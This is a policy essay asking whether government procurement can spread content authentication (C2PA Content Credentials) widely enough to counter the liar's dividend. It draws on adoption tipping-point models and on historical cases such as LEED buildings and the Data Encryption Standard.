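# Can government purchasing spread content authentication widely enough to counter the liar's dividend?

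## The liar's dividend and the case for state purchasing

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by falsely claiming that true evidence against them is fake. Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, named it in *Deep Fakes* (2019), an article about what would happen once anyone could make a convincing video of anyone else. One family of remedies is content authentication, which lets viewers check where a photo, video or recording came from and whether anyone has altered it since. The leading method is free to use, but most phones, apps and websites still don't support it. Governments buy a lot of equipment and publish many pictures, so some people have proposed that they might be able to make authentication common.

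A small incident in 2025 illustrates the liar's dividend. On 1 September an Instagram account called Washingtonianprobs posted a video of someone dropping a black bag and then something long and white out of an upper window of the White House. A White House official told TIME that it was a contractor doing regular maintenance while the president was away (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). Hours later reporters asked Donald Trump about the video. He said it had to be fake, because the windows are sealed and weigh about 600 pounds each. He also told them, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." Newsday (2025) asked Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, to examine the footage. He found none of the watermarks that AI tools sometimes insert, the shadows were physically consistent, and the flags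 moved naturally. A lack of AI traces doesn't prove that a video is real, but together with the official's statement it leaves little room for doubt.

The stakes were tiny, and Trump may have believed what he said about the windows, but the case is instructive because his own staff had already accounted for the video and he then described the tactic out loud. Similar denials have concerned graver matters. *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so* (2025), an Associated Press story on the site of the radio station AM 920 The Answer, reports that on the same day Venezuela's communications minister said footage of a deadly US strike on a boat, which Trump had posted himself, was very likely AI-made. In a March 2026 post, during the war with Iran, Trump called images of a huge rally in Tehran "totally AI generated" and said that Iran's explosive "kamikaze boats" did not exist. The Jerusalem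 Post noted that Reuters had verified footage of such boats appearing to attack two fuel tankers. Trump also accused Iran in that post of faking a successful attack on an American aircraft carrier, and Iranian state media had in fact claimed to have hit the ship. Denials tend to mix reasonable and unreasonable doubts in this way.

Chesney and Citron distinguished the liar's dividend, in which someone denies a real event, from the other harms they surveyed, in which someone uses a fake to convince people of an event that never happened. The liar can produce doctored footage that seems to contradict the accusation, but an expert may expose it. The liar can also call the genuine recording a deepfake. On their account, this second method works better the more people have heard about deepfakes, so successful media literacy campaigns also increase the dividend.

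Politicians were dismissing real evidence as fake before AI-generated media became common. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) cites a Spanish foreign minister who in 2017 dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", and an American mayor who called recordings of his own slurs "phony, engineered tapes" after experts had confirmed them. In the paper's survey experiments, such claims won politicians support when a scandal was reported in writing, but hardly any when it was shown on video. People also doubt real footage without a politician's prompting, which makes a false denial easier to believe. In March 2026, users of the social network Threads decided that the crowd behind Trump at a rally in Hebron, Kentucky, was AI-generated, because the phones held up in the audience showed a white wall where the crowd should have been. *Crowd Behind Trump At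 Kentucky Rally Was NOT AI-Generated* (Payne, 2026) explains that the phones were at a different angle from the television camera.

### Believing a fake, and being impersonated

Two related harms are often confused with the liar's dividend. One is deception, where people believe a fake. In January 2026 the White House published a realistic photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, edited to show her in tears after her arrest. The homeland security secretary's account had already posted the original, Associated Press (2026) reported. The other is impersonation, where somebody uses another person's face or voice. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a video appeared in which one candidate, Catherine Connolly, seemed to withdraw from the race; a news report in the AI Incident Database records that she went on to win. Impersonation usually works by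 deceiving someone, but the fake sex videos that Chesney and Citron discuss can humiliate a woman even if every viewer knows they are fake.

The three harms need separating because each requires something different from authentication. A person at risk of impersonation can act alone. If a public figure signs everything they publish, a forger has a harder time passing off an unsigned video as theirs. *Content Credentials* (2025), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency and its British, Canadian and Australian counterparts, makes this argument. The liar's dividend is harder to counter because the person in the footage wants to deny that it is real and has no reason to sign it. Any proof has to come from whoever recorded it, often a stranger with a phone.

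A remedy must also avoid undermining honest denials, since "that's a deepfake" sounds the same whether or not the speaker is telling the truth. DW's *Audio of JD Vance criticizing Elon Musk real?* found that initial analyses suggested a widely shared clip of the vice-president criticising Musk was artificial.

### How Content Credentials work

Content provenance is the record of a media file's origin, the tools used to make it and the edits made to it. Content Credentials are signed provenance records in a standard format. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body, publishes the standard, and anyone, including camera makers, may implement it for free. C2PA grew in 2021 out of one project led by Adobe and another led by Microsoft and the BBC.

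The camera first computes a hash, a short code produced by running the image data through a fixed mathematical function. With SHA2-256, one of the functions C2PA uses, the code is always 256 bits long, usually written as 64 characters, whatever the file's size. The same data always gives the same code, but brightening a single pixel gives an entirely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the picture.

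The camera then writes a manifest, a bundle of statements about the picture that C2PA calls assertions. They include what device took the picture, perhaps when and where, a small preview, and a hash that ties the statements to this image and no other. The camera lists the assertions in a summary called the claim and signs the claim, as C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes for this example. The camera signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that only that private key could have produced the signature. Finally, the camera embeds the manifest in the image file.

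Anyone can generate a public key, including a forger, so a certificate authority checks who an applicant is before issuing a certificate that links the key to a named holder. C2PA compares this to the system for secure websites, in which an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain name before issuing a certificate. C2PA uses a Trust List to establish which certificates to believe. In June 2025 it also launched a conformance programme, which tests whether cameras and software implement the standard correctly and securely. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed and more were waiting, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). That is not many for a coalition whose steering committee has included Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Sony.

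The viewer's app or website recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then checks the signature and looks for the signer on the Trust List. If everything matches, the credential is "valid", and if the signer is also listed, it is "trusted". The app can then show an icon that opens the picture's history. When somebody edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed record and keeps the old one. If they crop it in software that doesn't, the hash no longer matches.

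The third possible result is that the app finds no credential, and this is where the scheme is weakest. The manifest is metadata, extra information stored alongside the image, and it is easily lost. A screenshot doesn't include it, some programs remove it when they re-export the file, and social platforms often strip metadata on upload. The stripped copy looks just like a file that never had a credential.

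C2PA's solution, which it calls Durable Content Credentials, is to keep a copy of the manifest in online storage and link the content back to it with a watermark and a fingerprint. A watermark is a small amount of data hidden in the pixels or sound and designed to survive a screenshot or re-recording. It holds too little to carry the manifest itself, so it points to the stored copy. A fingerprint, like a hash, is a code computed from the content, but it is built to tolerate small changes, much as a music-matching service recognises a song from a noisy clip. Software computes the fingerprint again from the stripped copy and searches for a near match. Attackers can sometimes remove or imitate a watermark, and a fingerprint match is only probable. Both methods also depend on somebody running the database and on the viewer's app checking it.

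### What a valid signature proves

A trusted result shows that the file and its record have not changed since signing, and that the signer holds a key that a recognised authority has vouched for. The signer is usually a product, such as a camera model or an editing program. The core standard leaves out the photographer's identity, partly for privacy, though extensions can add it.

A content credential does not show whether a picture is true, as C2PA acknowledges. The NSA and its partners compare it to the nutrition label on food. A certified camera pointed at a staged scene, or at a screen playing a deepfake, will produce a valid credential, and a government can attach a valid credential to a doctored photograph. If the White House had attached a credential to its picture of Levy Armstrong, the signature would have proved that the White House published the picture, but the credential would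 have revealed the added tears only if the editing software had recorded them.

The opposite error is to read a missing credential as a sign of fakery, and the advice on this is less consistent. C2PA's explainer says it does not want a two-tier system in which unsigned media count as less trustworthy, but its deployment guidance of July 2026 advises treating content with missing credentials "cautiously". The NSA and its partners agree with the explainer but predict that, if credentials become common, the public will start to suspect anything without one. Adam Rose, a fellow at the Starling Lab, a data-integrity research programme based at Stanford, welcomes that prospect in Poynter (2026), because an absent record would then put audiences on guard. Liars would then find it harder to deny genuine footage that has a record, but easier to deny genuine footage that lacks one.

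### The argument for state purchasing

Chesney and Citron wrote in 2019 that authentication systems would have limited use until one became ubiquitous and effective enough for the dominant platforms to build it in, and even to require it for posting. Rose describes much the same adoption problem seven years later. A few Sony and Leica camera models attach Content Credentials, but the recipient's email, messaging app or news feed may have no way to show them.

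Content authentication depends on a signing side, which attaches proof to files, and a checking side, which verifies the proof and acts on the result. A camera maker gains little from adding signatures that no app displays, and a platform gains little from displaying signatures that hardly any files carry, so each can sensibly wait for the other.

A defender of state purchasing would say that the government can afford to be the first buyer. It buys cameras for police officers, soldiers and press offices, along with the software that edits, stores and publishes what they record. If those orders specify Content Credentials, suppliers have to do the engineering once and then have little reason to leave the feature out of the models they sell to everyone else. Private adoption that follows from government adoption or purchasing in this way is called spillover. Orders would also bring business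 to certificate authorities and give more firms a reason to join the conformance queue. C2PA has begun writing guidance for such customers, which a procurement officer could copy into a contract almost unchanged. It tells buyers to make vendors demonstrate that credentials are added without staff having to switch anything on, survive the buyer's whole workflow, and are recognised by other people's checking tools.

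Governments publish official photographs, disaster warnings, court recordings and ministerial videos, and newspapers reprint many of them. If all of these carried a provenance record and a clickable icon, as pictures on the US Defense Department's media site already can, people would see the icon often enough to learn what it means, and news organisations would have a reason to keep the record intact. The NSA and its partners come close to this position when they call for widespread adoption across the information ecosystem, in which they include defence suppliers. A defender of state purchasing could add that a government's choice of what to buy for itself interferes less with private speech than a law dictating how everyone makes videos.

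The case for state purchasing depends heavily on how large a customer the state is. It must be a dominant buyer of police body cameras, but it is surely a minor buyer of phones, which produce most embarrassing footage. Nobody in government bought the device that filmed the White House window. For a signature to have helped there, the phone would have had to sign the video, Instagram would have had to keep and display the record, and viewers would have had to trust it over the president's word. State purchasing directly affects none of those steps, so the argument depends on spillover.

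Purchasing is also only one of the things a government can do with a standard, and four levers are easy to confuse:

- An own-use mandate is a rule that government bodies must use a standard in their own systems. In 2015 the White House budget office ordered US agencies to put their public websites on encrypted connections.
- A purchasing requirement is a rule that products sold to the government must support a standard. In 2007 the US Defense Department began to require a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, in the new computers it bought.
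- A seeding purchase is a government order placed to give a new product its first market. In the 1990s the US government bought several thousand telephones containing the Clipper encryption chip in the hope that private customers would follow.
- A general mandate is a law that binds private firms whether or not they sell to the government. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, obliges companies that provide AI systems to make their output detectable as artificial.

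The case for state purchasing relies on the first three. Only a general mandate can reach a phone maker or a social platform that doesn't care about government business.

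## How a large buyer could tip adoption

When camera makers and platforms each wait for the other to adopt content authentication, they face an old problem in computer security. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) presented a simple model of this problem when the US government wanted safer versions of the internet's basic protocols and nobody knew whether network operators would install them. The model provides a numerical target for government purchasing.

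Each user in the model pays a cost c to adopt a technology and gets a benefit that depends on x, the share of all users who have adopted. The benefit follows a curve that Ozment and Schechter adapted from two earlier researchers, Odlyzko and Tilly, who valued a network to each member by the logarithm of its size. New members add less and less as the network grows. The formula is

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1.

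Here ln is the natural logarithm and M is the most the technology can be worth to a user. Q makes the curve reach M exactly when everyone has joined. A user adopts once B(x) exceeds c. Users can see what others have done, can switch immediately and lose nothing by waiting, so nobody has a reason to go first.

Suppose M = 3 and c = 1, so universal adoption would be worth three times what it costs. Q is then about 19.1. When 1% of users have adopted, the benefit is only 0.17, so a new adopter would lose money. The benefit exceeds the cost once 1 + 19.1x is greater than e, or about 2.72, which happens at x = 0.09. This 9% is the tipping point, the share of adopters beyond which others adopt without further pressure. Everyone would be better off at 100%, but a technology with no adopters will not gain any without outside pressure.

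The tipping point depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Ozment and Schechter also describe an older rule, Metcalfe's law, under which each new member adds the same value as the last. With that straight line and the same M and c, the tipping point is 33%. The 9% figure therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for Content Credentials.

### Getting past the tipping point

The most direct strategy is what Ozment and Schechter call a partial mandate. Some authority makes enough users adopt a technology to push x past the tipping point, and the rest follow voluntarily. A government can do this by mandating the technology for its own agencies and, through purchasing requirements, for the firms that do business with it.

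A mandate that covers too few users to tip adoption leaves them with a loss. If the state can bring in only 5% of users, each gets a benefit of 0.67 for a cost of 1, and the state must either cover the loss or put up with their resistance. Visa and Mastercard's requirement that online merchants encrypt their web pages also fell short. Encryption became common among shops and banks but spread little further. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates for encrypted sites, compared with 40 million registered .com names.

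Adoption may not even hold at 5%. In *Bootstrapping*, a stalled technology keeps the users it has, but *Building a Sovereign Benchmark The Limits of Private Coordination* (2026) models institutions that reconsider from time to time whether to keep using a shared reference. Below the critical share, fewer institutions choose the reference than already use it, so the network shrinks. On that model, if a government orders signing cameras once and then loses interest, adoption could fall back to where it started.

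A government can also subsidize adoption, either by rewarding adopters or by paying for shared software that lowers the cost for everybody. In the example, cutting the cost by slightly more than a third, to below 0.67, would let the state's 5% tip the rest. A third strategy is to bundle the technology with something that early adopters want for its own sake. For instance, a supplier might sell signing cameras with secure storage, which a police force would pay for even if nobody outside the force checked a signature.

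The last strategy is to find a subnetwork, a group that gets most of the benefit from using the technology internally. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices. SSH, a tool for controlling a distant computer securely, spread in a similar way, because staff mostly used it to log in to their own organisation's machines and an administrator could switch everyone over at once. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), lists fraud prevention and risk management among the internal uses of Content Credentials. An insurer, for example, could use photographs signed by its assessors' cameras.

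But a technology adopted inside an organisation can also fail to spread beyond it. Companies used IPsec, a standard for encrypting and authenticating internet traffic, to give employees a private connection to the office. Ozment and Schechter found that this did not increase its use elsewhere, because outsiders gained nothing from it. Similarly, a police force that signs body-camera footage and checks it only in its own evidence system would not help authentication spread to others.

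### Genuine messages without a signature

Authentication faces a further difficulty that fax machines did not. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice, and he can't tell whether she signs her email. If she signs all of it, the message is a forgery and Bob should throw it away, but if she has never adopted signing, it may well be genuine.

If a receiver accepts unsigned messages, a forger can leave off the signature, so learning to check signatures gains the receiver almost nothing. If the receiver rejects all unsigned messages, he also loses genuine ones until nearly everyone signs. Ozment and Schechter therefore add the cost of cutting off non-signers to the ordinary cost of adoption.

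They give no formula for the extra cost. As an illustration, suppose it is 3(1 − x), which falls in a straight line from 3, the most the technology could ever be worth, to zero as the last users begin to sign. A user now adopts only if ln(1 + 19.1x) is greater than 1 + 3(1 − x), and the tipping point rises from 9% to about 53%. The table shows where this leaves a state that can commit 5%, 10% or 60% of all users.

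| Share the state commits | Benefit per adopter | Cost with nobody cut off | Cost with non-signers cut off | Do others follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 3.85 | No, in either case |
| 10% | 1.07 | 1.00 | 3.70 | Only if nobody is cut off |
| 60% | 2.52 | 1.00 | 2.20 | Yes, in both cases |

A government that buys a tenth of the market could start the spread of an ordinary network technology, but not of authentication. Even if it paid the whole basic cost of 1 for every user, the extra cost alone would keep the tipping point at about 33%, and no government buys a third of the world's phones.

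In practice checks also fail for innocent reasons. Trammell (2018), in *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, a draft for internet engineers, argues that when false alarms far outnumber real attacks, users have an overwhelming incentive to switch the check off. About 15% of the internet's core networks were checking the origin of routing announcements, the messages that direct traffic between networks, and two thirds of those compromised by giving failing announcements a lower priority instead of rejecting them. C2PA's advice to treat media without valid credentials "cautiously" is a similar compromise with the same weakness, because a forger can still succeed when people are only a little cautious.

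Treating missing credentials as a sign of fakery would usually produce false alarms for photos and video. So many files lose their credentials on the way to the viewer that, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a manifest is evidence when present but viewers can conclude nothing from its absence. The first consumer camera to attach credentials, Leica's M11-P, came out only in October 2023. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance without secure hardware inside it, so older equipment can't simply be updated to do so. They expect that some legitimate media will always lack secure provenance, and they want research on how to keep the public from discrediting such media.

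Some people who could sign will choose not to. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* describes photographers who deliberately take cameras without the standard into hostile places, for fear that someone could use the metadata to track them. The most dangerous reporting then "arrives looking the least verified". The human rights group WITNESS had already raised the general worry in *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), asking who such systems would exclude and what would happen if the checkmarks worked "too well". In the model, x never reaches 1, and the people left outside are often the ones whose footage a government would most like to deny.

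The email problem may not carry over to media, because Bob has to accept or reject each message, while someone looking at a photograph can give it more or less weight. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that provenance can raise confidence in verified content even when most content has no label. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a missing credential leaves the origin unresolved, while a conflict between the picture and its signed history gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate. A signature on a recording that a politician wants to deny would therefore be useful even if only 2% of other recordings had one, provided that the audience could check it and trusted the signer.

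Spotting fakes by their missing signatures requires nearly universal signing, but countering the liar's dividend by backing up a genuine recording requires only that this recording be signed and that viewers can see the signature. The 53% therefore overstates the hurdle for the second use. The chicken-and-egg problem remains, though. Early on, a bystander's phone is unlikely to sign the recording and the platform is unlikely to show the signature, so the chance of both is very small.

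### Publishing "I sign everything"

Bob's problem is that he doesn't know whether Alice signs her messages. If she publishes a statement that she signs everything, Bob can reject unsigned messages in her name and still accept them from everyone else. Most of the extra cost disappears because he no longer has to reject everyone who doesn't sign. If all of it disappeared, the tipping point in the example would return to 9%. If half of it remained, because half of the unsigned messages came from people with no published statement, the tipping point would be about 33%.

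The statement must itself be secure, or an attacker could hide it and get unsigned forgeries accepted. Ozment and Schechter proposed putting it in a signed version of the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, where Bob could detect tampering. SSH used a simpler method that needed no directory. It remembered which machines had proved their identity and expected the same proof next time, which worked because people kept returning to the same few machines. Domain owners now make such statements on a large scale through email policies that tell receivers what to do with unauthenticated mail sent in their name.

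A government could make the same promise about its own media. If a ministry announced that all of its videos carried Content Credentials, journalists could treat an unsigned one as suspect. But on platforms that strip the credentials on upload, every copy of a genuine ministry video would look suspect too.

The promise also needs a named sender. It protects the ministry against impersonation, but the White House window video came from an Instagram account that had promised nothing, and viewers wanted to know whether the scene was real. The closest thing to a useful promise in that case would be that every phone of a given model signs its videos. The state could make that kind of promise true for the equipment it buys. If every body camera in a police force signed its footage by default, people would have reason to suspect an unsigned clip that supposedly came from one, and the force would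 have a hard time disowning a signed clip.

### Does public purchasing change what private buyers do?

In the model, a large buyer can tip a market. Whether governments have done so is hard to establish empirically, because a government that buys something is often following the same trend as other buyers.

The most careful study concerns green buildings. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) looked at California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a private certification scheme that dates from 1998. They examined whether private developers in those cities, who were not subject to the rules, registered more buildings for LEED between 2001 and 2008.

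Cities that pass such rules tend to be larger, richer and greener, so comparing them directly with other cities would mislead. Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 cities that had a rule with 180 that had none, using population and the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a proxy for environmental taste. After matching, the two groups also had similar income, education and numbers of solar installations, though these were not used in the matching. They left out the four largest cities, all of which had rules, because no comparable city lacked one.

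Each year that a rule was in force was associated with 2.1 more private LEED registrations, nearly 30% of the 7.4 that the average city in the comparison accumulated over the period. The number of local architects, contractors and other professionals who passed the LEED exam rose by 9.2 a year, or 22%, though that estimate is statistically weaker.

Simcoe and Toffel then made the same comparison for neighbouring cities that had no rule of their own. On average, 80 neighbours gained 0.15 more private registrations a year (12%) and 0.7 more accredited professionals (10%) than 291 matched controls. These effects are small, but favourable treatment from a city's own planning office could not have produced them.

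The spillover looks real, but its size is uncertain. When Simcoe and Toffel compared each city with itself before and after a rule, the effect in neighbouring cities was still distinguishable from chance, but the effect in the cities with rules, though positive, was not. Professionals in the neighbouring cities were also earning accreditation faster than those in the control cities before the rules took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate ahead of a rule may explain this.

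Their evidence on how the rules worked matters most to the argument for state purchasing. The rules did not have a larger effect in greener cities, as they should have if they worked by publicising LEED, since more people there would have wanted such buildings once they heard of them. Nor was the effect larger in small markets, where competition was weak, as it should have been if the rules worked by making existing suppliers cheaper. The remaining explanation was that the rules broke a deadlock in which developers waited for architects who knew the standard and architects waited for developers who wanted it.

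To test whether each side responded to the other, Simcoe and Toffel needed changes in one side that were unrelated to the other. They used rules passed 25 to 50 miles away, which prompt architects who also work locally to get trained but should not otherwise influence local developers. A rise of one log point in the number of accredited professionals nearby (somewhat less than a tripling) led to 0.56 more private registrations. To measure the reverse effect, they used differences in how much cities were building, and found that each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals. A deadlock requires both effects, but finding both doesn't prove there was one.

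Two other studies support the same conclusion. Corts (2010), in *Building out alternative fuel retail infrastructure*, examined government fleets of cars that run on either petrol or E85, a fuel that is mostly ethanol. Where governments bought such cars, more local filling stations began to sell the fuel. Content Credentials are closely similar in structure, with signing cameras corresponding to the cars and platforms that check credentials corresponding to the filling stations. Corts explains in *Flex Fuel Vehicles and Alternative Fuel Infrastructure* that the cars typically cost no more than petrol-only models, so the policy was nearly free. Signing may also prove nearly free once a manufacturer has written the software.

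The third study is about software. In September 2012 the French prime minister ordered government departments to consider open source software, which anyone may use and modify, whenever they bought or overhauled a system. Nagle (2019), in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, compared France with other European countries before and after the order, and found that it increased the number of French companies using open source by 0.6% to 5.4% a year. Italy passed a very similar law at almost the same time but never enforced it, and saw no comparable gains in open source activity. Because the estimate rests on one country's order, some other development in France could explain part of the increase, but the Italian case makes a general European trend an unlikely explanation. It also suggests that a purchasing rule has little effect unless it is enforced.

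None of these studies concerns a security standard, and Simcoe and Toffel warn against extending their result to markets where the government buys little, adopters gain little directly, or the technology is already mature. LEED was just emerging as the leading standard when the cities adopted their purchasing policies, and Content Credentials are so far at a similar stage, so maturity is less of a problem than the other two conditions.

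Government accounts for 26% of American spending on building maintenance and repair and, according to a figure Nagle cites, up to 27% of software firms' revenue. If a government provided a similar share of revenue for makers of cameras and editing software, and if revenue were a fair guide to adoption, it would be well above the 9% in the example and well below the 53%. Its share of phone makers' revenue is far smaller.

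The larger difference is in how directly adopters benefit. A LEED building rents for 3% to 5% more even if no other building in the city is certified, and a filling station earns money on every gallon of E85. Security standards vary widely in this respect. Trammell credits the success of web encryption partly to the immediate benefit each site got from adopting it, whereas a network gains little from securing its routing announcements until almost all other networks have done the same. A newspaper that wants to prove its pictures are its own is closer to the position of the websites, while a phone maker that adds signatures no app displays is closer to that of the networks, and its customers won't pay extra for the signatures.

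The effect on suppliers should carry over best from green building to content authentication. Architects who learned LEED for a town hall could use it on the next office block, and a camera maker could likewise reuse its signing software. But the architects' skill spread because they worked for both public and private clients. A social platform doesn't supply the state with cameras, so it learns nothing from the order.

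## The Data Encryption Standard and the Trusted Platform Module

The spread of two American security standards is often credited to federal buying. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method of scrambling data that the US government published in 1977, became the usual protection for cash machines and bank transfers. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores encryption keys, is now in most office computers. Federal agencies had to use DES, and the Defense Department had to buy computers with the chip. The question is how much these requirements contributed to the spread of each standard.

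In the early 1970s hardly anyone outside the military and the intelligence agencies used encryption. IBM and a few smaller firms were developing it for banks, to protect the PINs that customers typed into cash machines. The firms' products did not work with one another. Leech and Chinworth (2001), in *The Economic Impacts of NIST's Data Encryption Standard (DES) Program*, argue that this raised costs and put customers off buying any of them. Their study was commissioned by NIST, the US government's standards institute, which had begun the DES project when it was still called the National Bureau of Standards.

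A 1965 law allowed NIST to set standards for the computers that federal agencies bought and used. In May 1973 the agency asked the public for an encryption algorithm that anyone could build into a product, but it received no suitable submissions. IBM, which had been working on encryption for banks, responded to a second request in August 1974. It offered free licences if the government adopted its algorithm as a standard, rather than keeping the algorithm to itself as an advantage in selling cash machines, because some of its managers thought a trusted common method would enlarge the whole market. IBM also expected to profit from making the chips.

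DES scrambles data in 64-bit blocks. A secret 56-bit key selects one of about 72 quadrillion ways to scramble a block, and the same key unscrambles it. The algorithm is public. The cryptographer Martin Hellman objected that the key was too short. He estimated that $20 million would buy a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, that could try every key in about 20 hours. Critics also suspected the National Security Agency (NSA), which had advised IBM on changes to the design, of planting a trapdoor, or hidden weakness. A Senate committee's staff found no tampering, and NIST invited the critics to two public workshops, where nobody identified a trapdoor.

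### Agencies, banks and the Treasury

Smid and Branstad (1988), who both worked on computer security at NIST, describe what happened next in *The Data Encryption Standard*. Steps by the government alternated with steps by the banks.

| Year | Federal government | Banks and industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | DES takes effect; agencies must use it for unclassified data they encrypt; NIST starts testing products | IBM and Collins Communication pass the first tests |
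| 1979–80 | | The American Bankers Association publishes standards for handling PINs and keys |
| 1981 | | The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body, adopts the algorithm |
| 1982 | A federal standard adds rules on locks, alarms and self-testing for DES equipment | ANSI publishes a PIN standard for banks |
| 1984 | The Treasury orders authentication of its electronic payments | |
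| 1985 | | ANSI publishes banking standards for authenticating retail messages and managing keys |
| 1988 | The Treasury's deadline for existing systems; the government renews DES for five years | |

The Treasury's order is the step closest to content authentication. It required the department to authenticate payment messages immediately in new systems and by 1988 in existing ones. To authenticate a message with DES, the sender encrypts it block by block, feeding each result into the next step, and attaches the last block as a checksum. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key. If somebody has changed $1900 to $9100 in transit, the checksums differ. The Treasury also certified the equipment, and vendors had to use DES to qualify.

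The signing and checking sides of this arrangement are easy to bring together because the two parties already do business, they share a key, and either can refuse a payment that lacks a checksum. A shared key would be useless for a news photograph, because everyone able to check the picture could also forge the signature. Content Credentials therefore need separate keys for signing and checking.

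Bankers had been writing DES into their own standards for five years when the Treasury acted. They had large sums to protect. By 1988 one clearing house in New York used DES to protect about 560,000 messages a week, worth $1.5 trillion in total. The Treasury's rule gave equipment makers another customer and probably led some banks to adopt DES sooner, but it did not introduce banks to DES.

### How much of the demand was federal?

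In January 1987 about 20 companies were making DES hardware, according to an appendix on DES in a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, *The Data Encryption Standard*, but NIST had validated 28 products from only 11 of them. Companies needed validation to sell to federal agencies, and some did not seek it, presumably because they had enough private customers. Federal rules also required DES to be in hardware until the early 1990s, while many companies wrote it as software. When NIST began to validate software in 1994, the number of validations doubled from six to 12 in a year, and it reached 19 in 1997.

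Federal agencies were still substantial customers. The Defense Department was among the largest federal buyers of DES devices, the Energy Department had more than 30 networks using them, and the Justice Department was installing 20,000 DES radios. Orders like these must have helped manufacturers cover their development costs.

Smid and Branstad give a different reason for private adoption. They say the government's endorsement implied that the algorithm was secure. A bank in 1977 had no good way to judge an encryption algorithm, and most of those available were wartime designs, vendors' secrets or classified. NIST published an algorithm that outsiders could attack, the government vouched for it, and over the years nobody found a practical way to break it other than trying every key. Customers could also tell from NIST's tests which devices implemented it correctly. The endorsement, the public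 scrutiny and the tests would have been useful to a bank even if the government had bought very little.

A dispute in the 1980s lets us separate the effect of government endorsement from that of government purchasing. The NSA decided to replace DES in government equipment with its own secret algorithms, supplied inside sealed modules made by selected companies. It announced it would stop endorsing DES equipment in 1988. Bankers objected. *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1987) reports that they had already spent several million dollars on DES equipment and doubted they could use secret American algorithms abroad. The American Bankers Association spent 16 months explaining this to the NSA. When NIST asked in 1987 whether to keep DES, 31 of the 33 responses were in favor, and the government renewed it.

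So the banks did not follow when federal demand shifted to a product that suited them badly. This suggests that federal purchasing influenced private buyers less than the qualities of the product did, although the test is imperfect because DES remained an official standard throughout. The Clipper chip of the 1990s was a later attempt to move private customers to a secret government algorithm. The Office of Technology Assessment asked computer audit directors at Fortune 100 firms about a 1984 presidential directive that had widened the NSA's role in protecting unclassified information. Seventeen of the 23 who answered said it had made no difference to their firms. But the office also concluded that federal standards had a "leveraging effect" on the private sector, especially in cryptography.

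DES also had few rivals at first. The best-known alternative, RSA, came out shortly after DES and required a paid licence. Its inventors designed it for a somewhat different job, and companies often used the two together. The Swiss IDEA algorithm arrived only in the early 1990s. By then DES had competition, and a 1992 survey found that 35% of encryption hardware models supported only other algorithms.

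Outside banking, DES spread slowly. In 1992, 15 years after it became a federal standard, the equipment maker Racal told NIST that large corporations had only recently begun to understand its value. Hellman, by then a supporter of renewing the standard, wrote that the whole encryption market had grown more slowly than the threats warranted. Yet a company could benefit from DES even if no other company used it. A firm with two offices, for example, could encrypt the line between them by putting a device at each end. In the model described earlier, the tipping point for DES was therefore close to zero. Content Credentials lack this advantage when a camera's owner wants to convince strangers.

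### Where the billion-dollar benefits come from

Leech and Chinworth's study is the most detailed attempt to put a value on the government's role. They first planned to ask manufacturers and users what would have happened without DES, but the companies could not remember or had no usable records. Leech and Chinworth instead used the Federal Reserve's published figures on what banks spent to process transactions.

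They reasoned that DES made electronic transactions safe, and that electronic transactions were cheaper than paper ones. They estimated that in 1982 a small bank saved 24 cents on each electronic deposit and 4 cents on each electronic withdrawal. The average small bank handled about 28,000 electronic deposits and 90,000 electronic withdrawals that year, so it saved a little over $10,000. Across 13,480 small banks, that comes to about $140 million. Large banks saved another $41 million.

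Leech and Chinworth then had to decide how many years of savings to credit to the government. People from the industry told them that banks would have agreed on their own standard anyway, between six months and six years later. Assuming a three-year delay, the benefits were 58 times what NIST and the NSA had spent. Assuming six years, they were 145 times the spending, and the net benefit was about $1.2 billion in 2000 dollars.

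The ratios look generous. Leech and Chinworth had no separate costs for paper and electronic transactions in the 1970s, so they applied the relative costs of 1997–98, which they acknowledge overstates the savings. They also credited DES with the savings on every electronic transaction, although banks had other ways to protect them, such as an algorithm IBM had already patented for cash machines. Their total for 1977 is $32 million, even though the standard took effect only in July of that year and just two products passed NIST's tests. The costs cover only the $2.3 million that the two agencies spent. The appendix on DES estimates that IBM spent $6 million to $10 million by 1977, though it might have spent some of that on its banking products anyway. The study also omits every user except retail banks, which makes the ratios lower.

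More important for the argument about state purchasing, the study assumes that the government brought DES forward by three to six years and calculates what that time was worth. It does not test whether the government caused DES to spread. By the industry's own account, then, the government made the standard arrive sooner. Even that might be valuable for content authentication, since generated video is improving quickly, but it is a smaller claim than saying that the government rescued a technology that would otherwise have failed.

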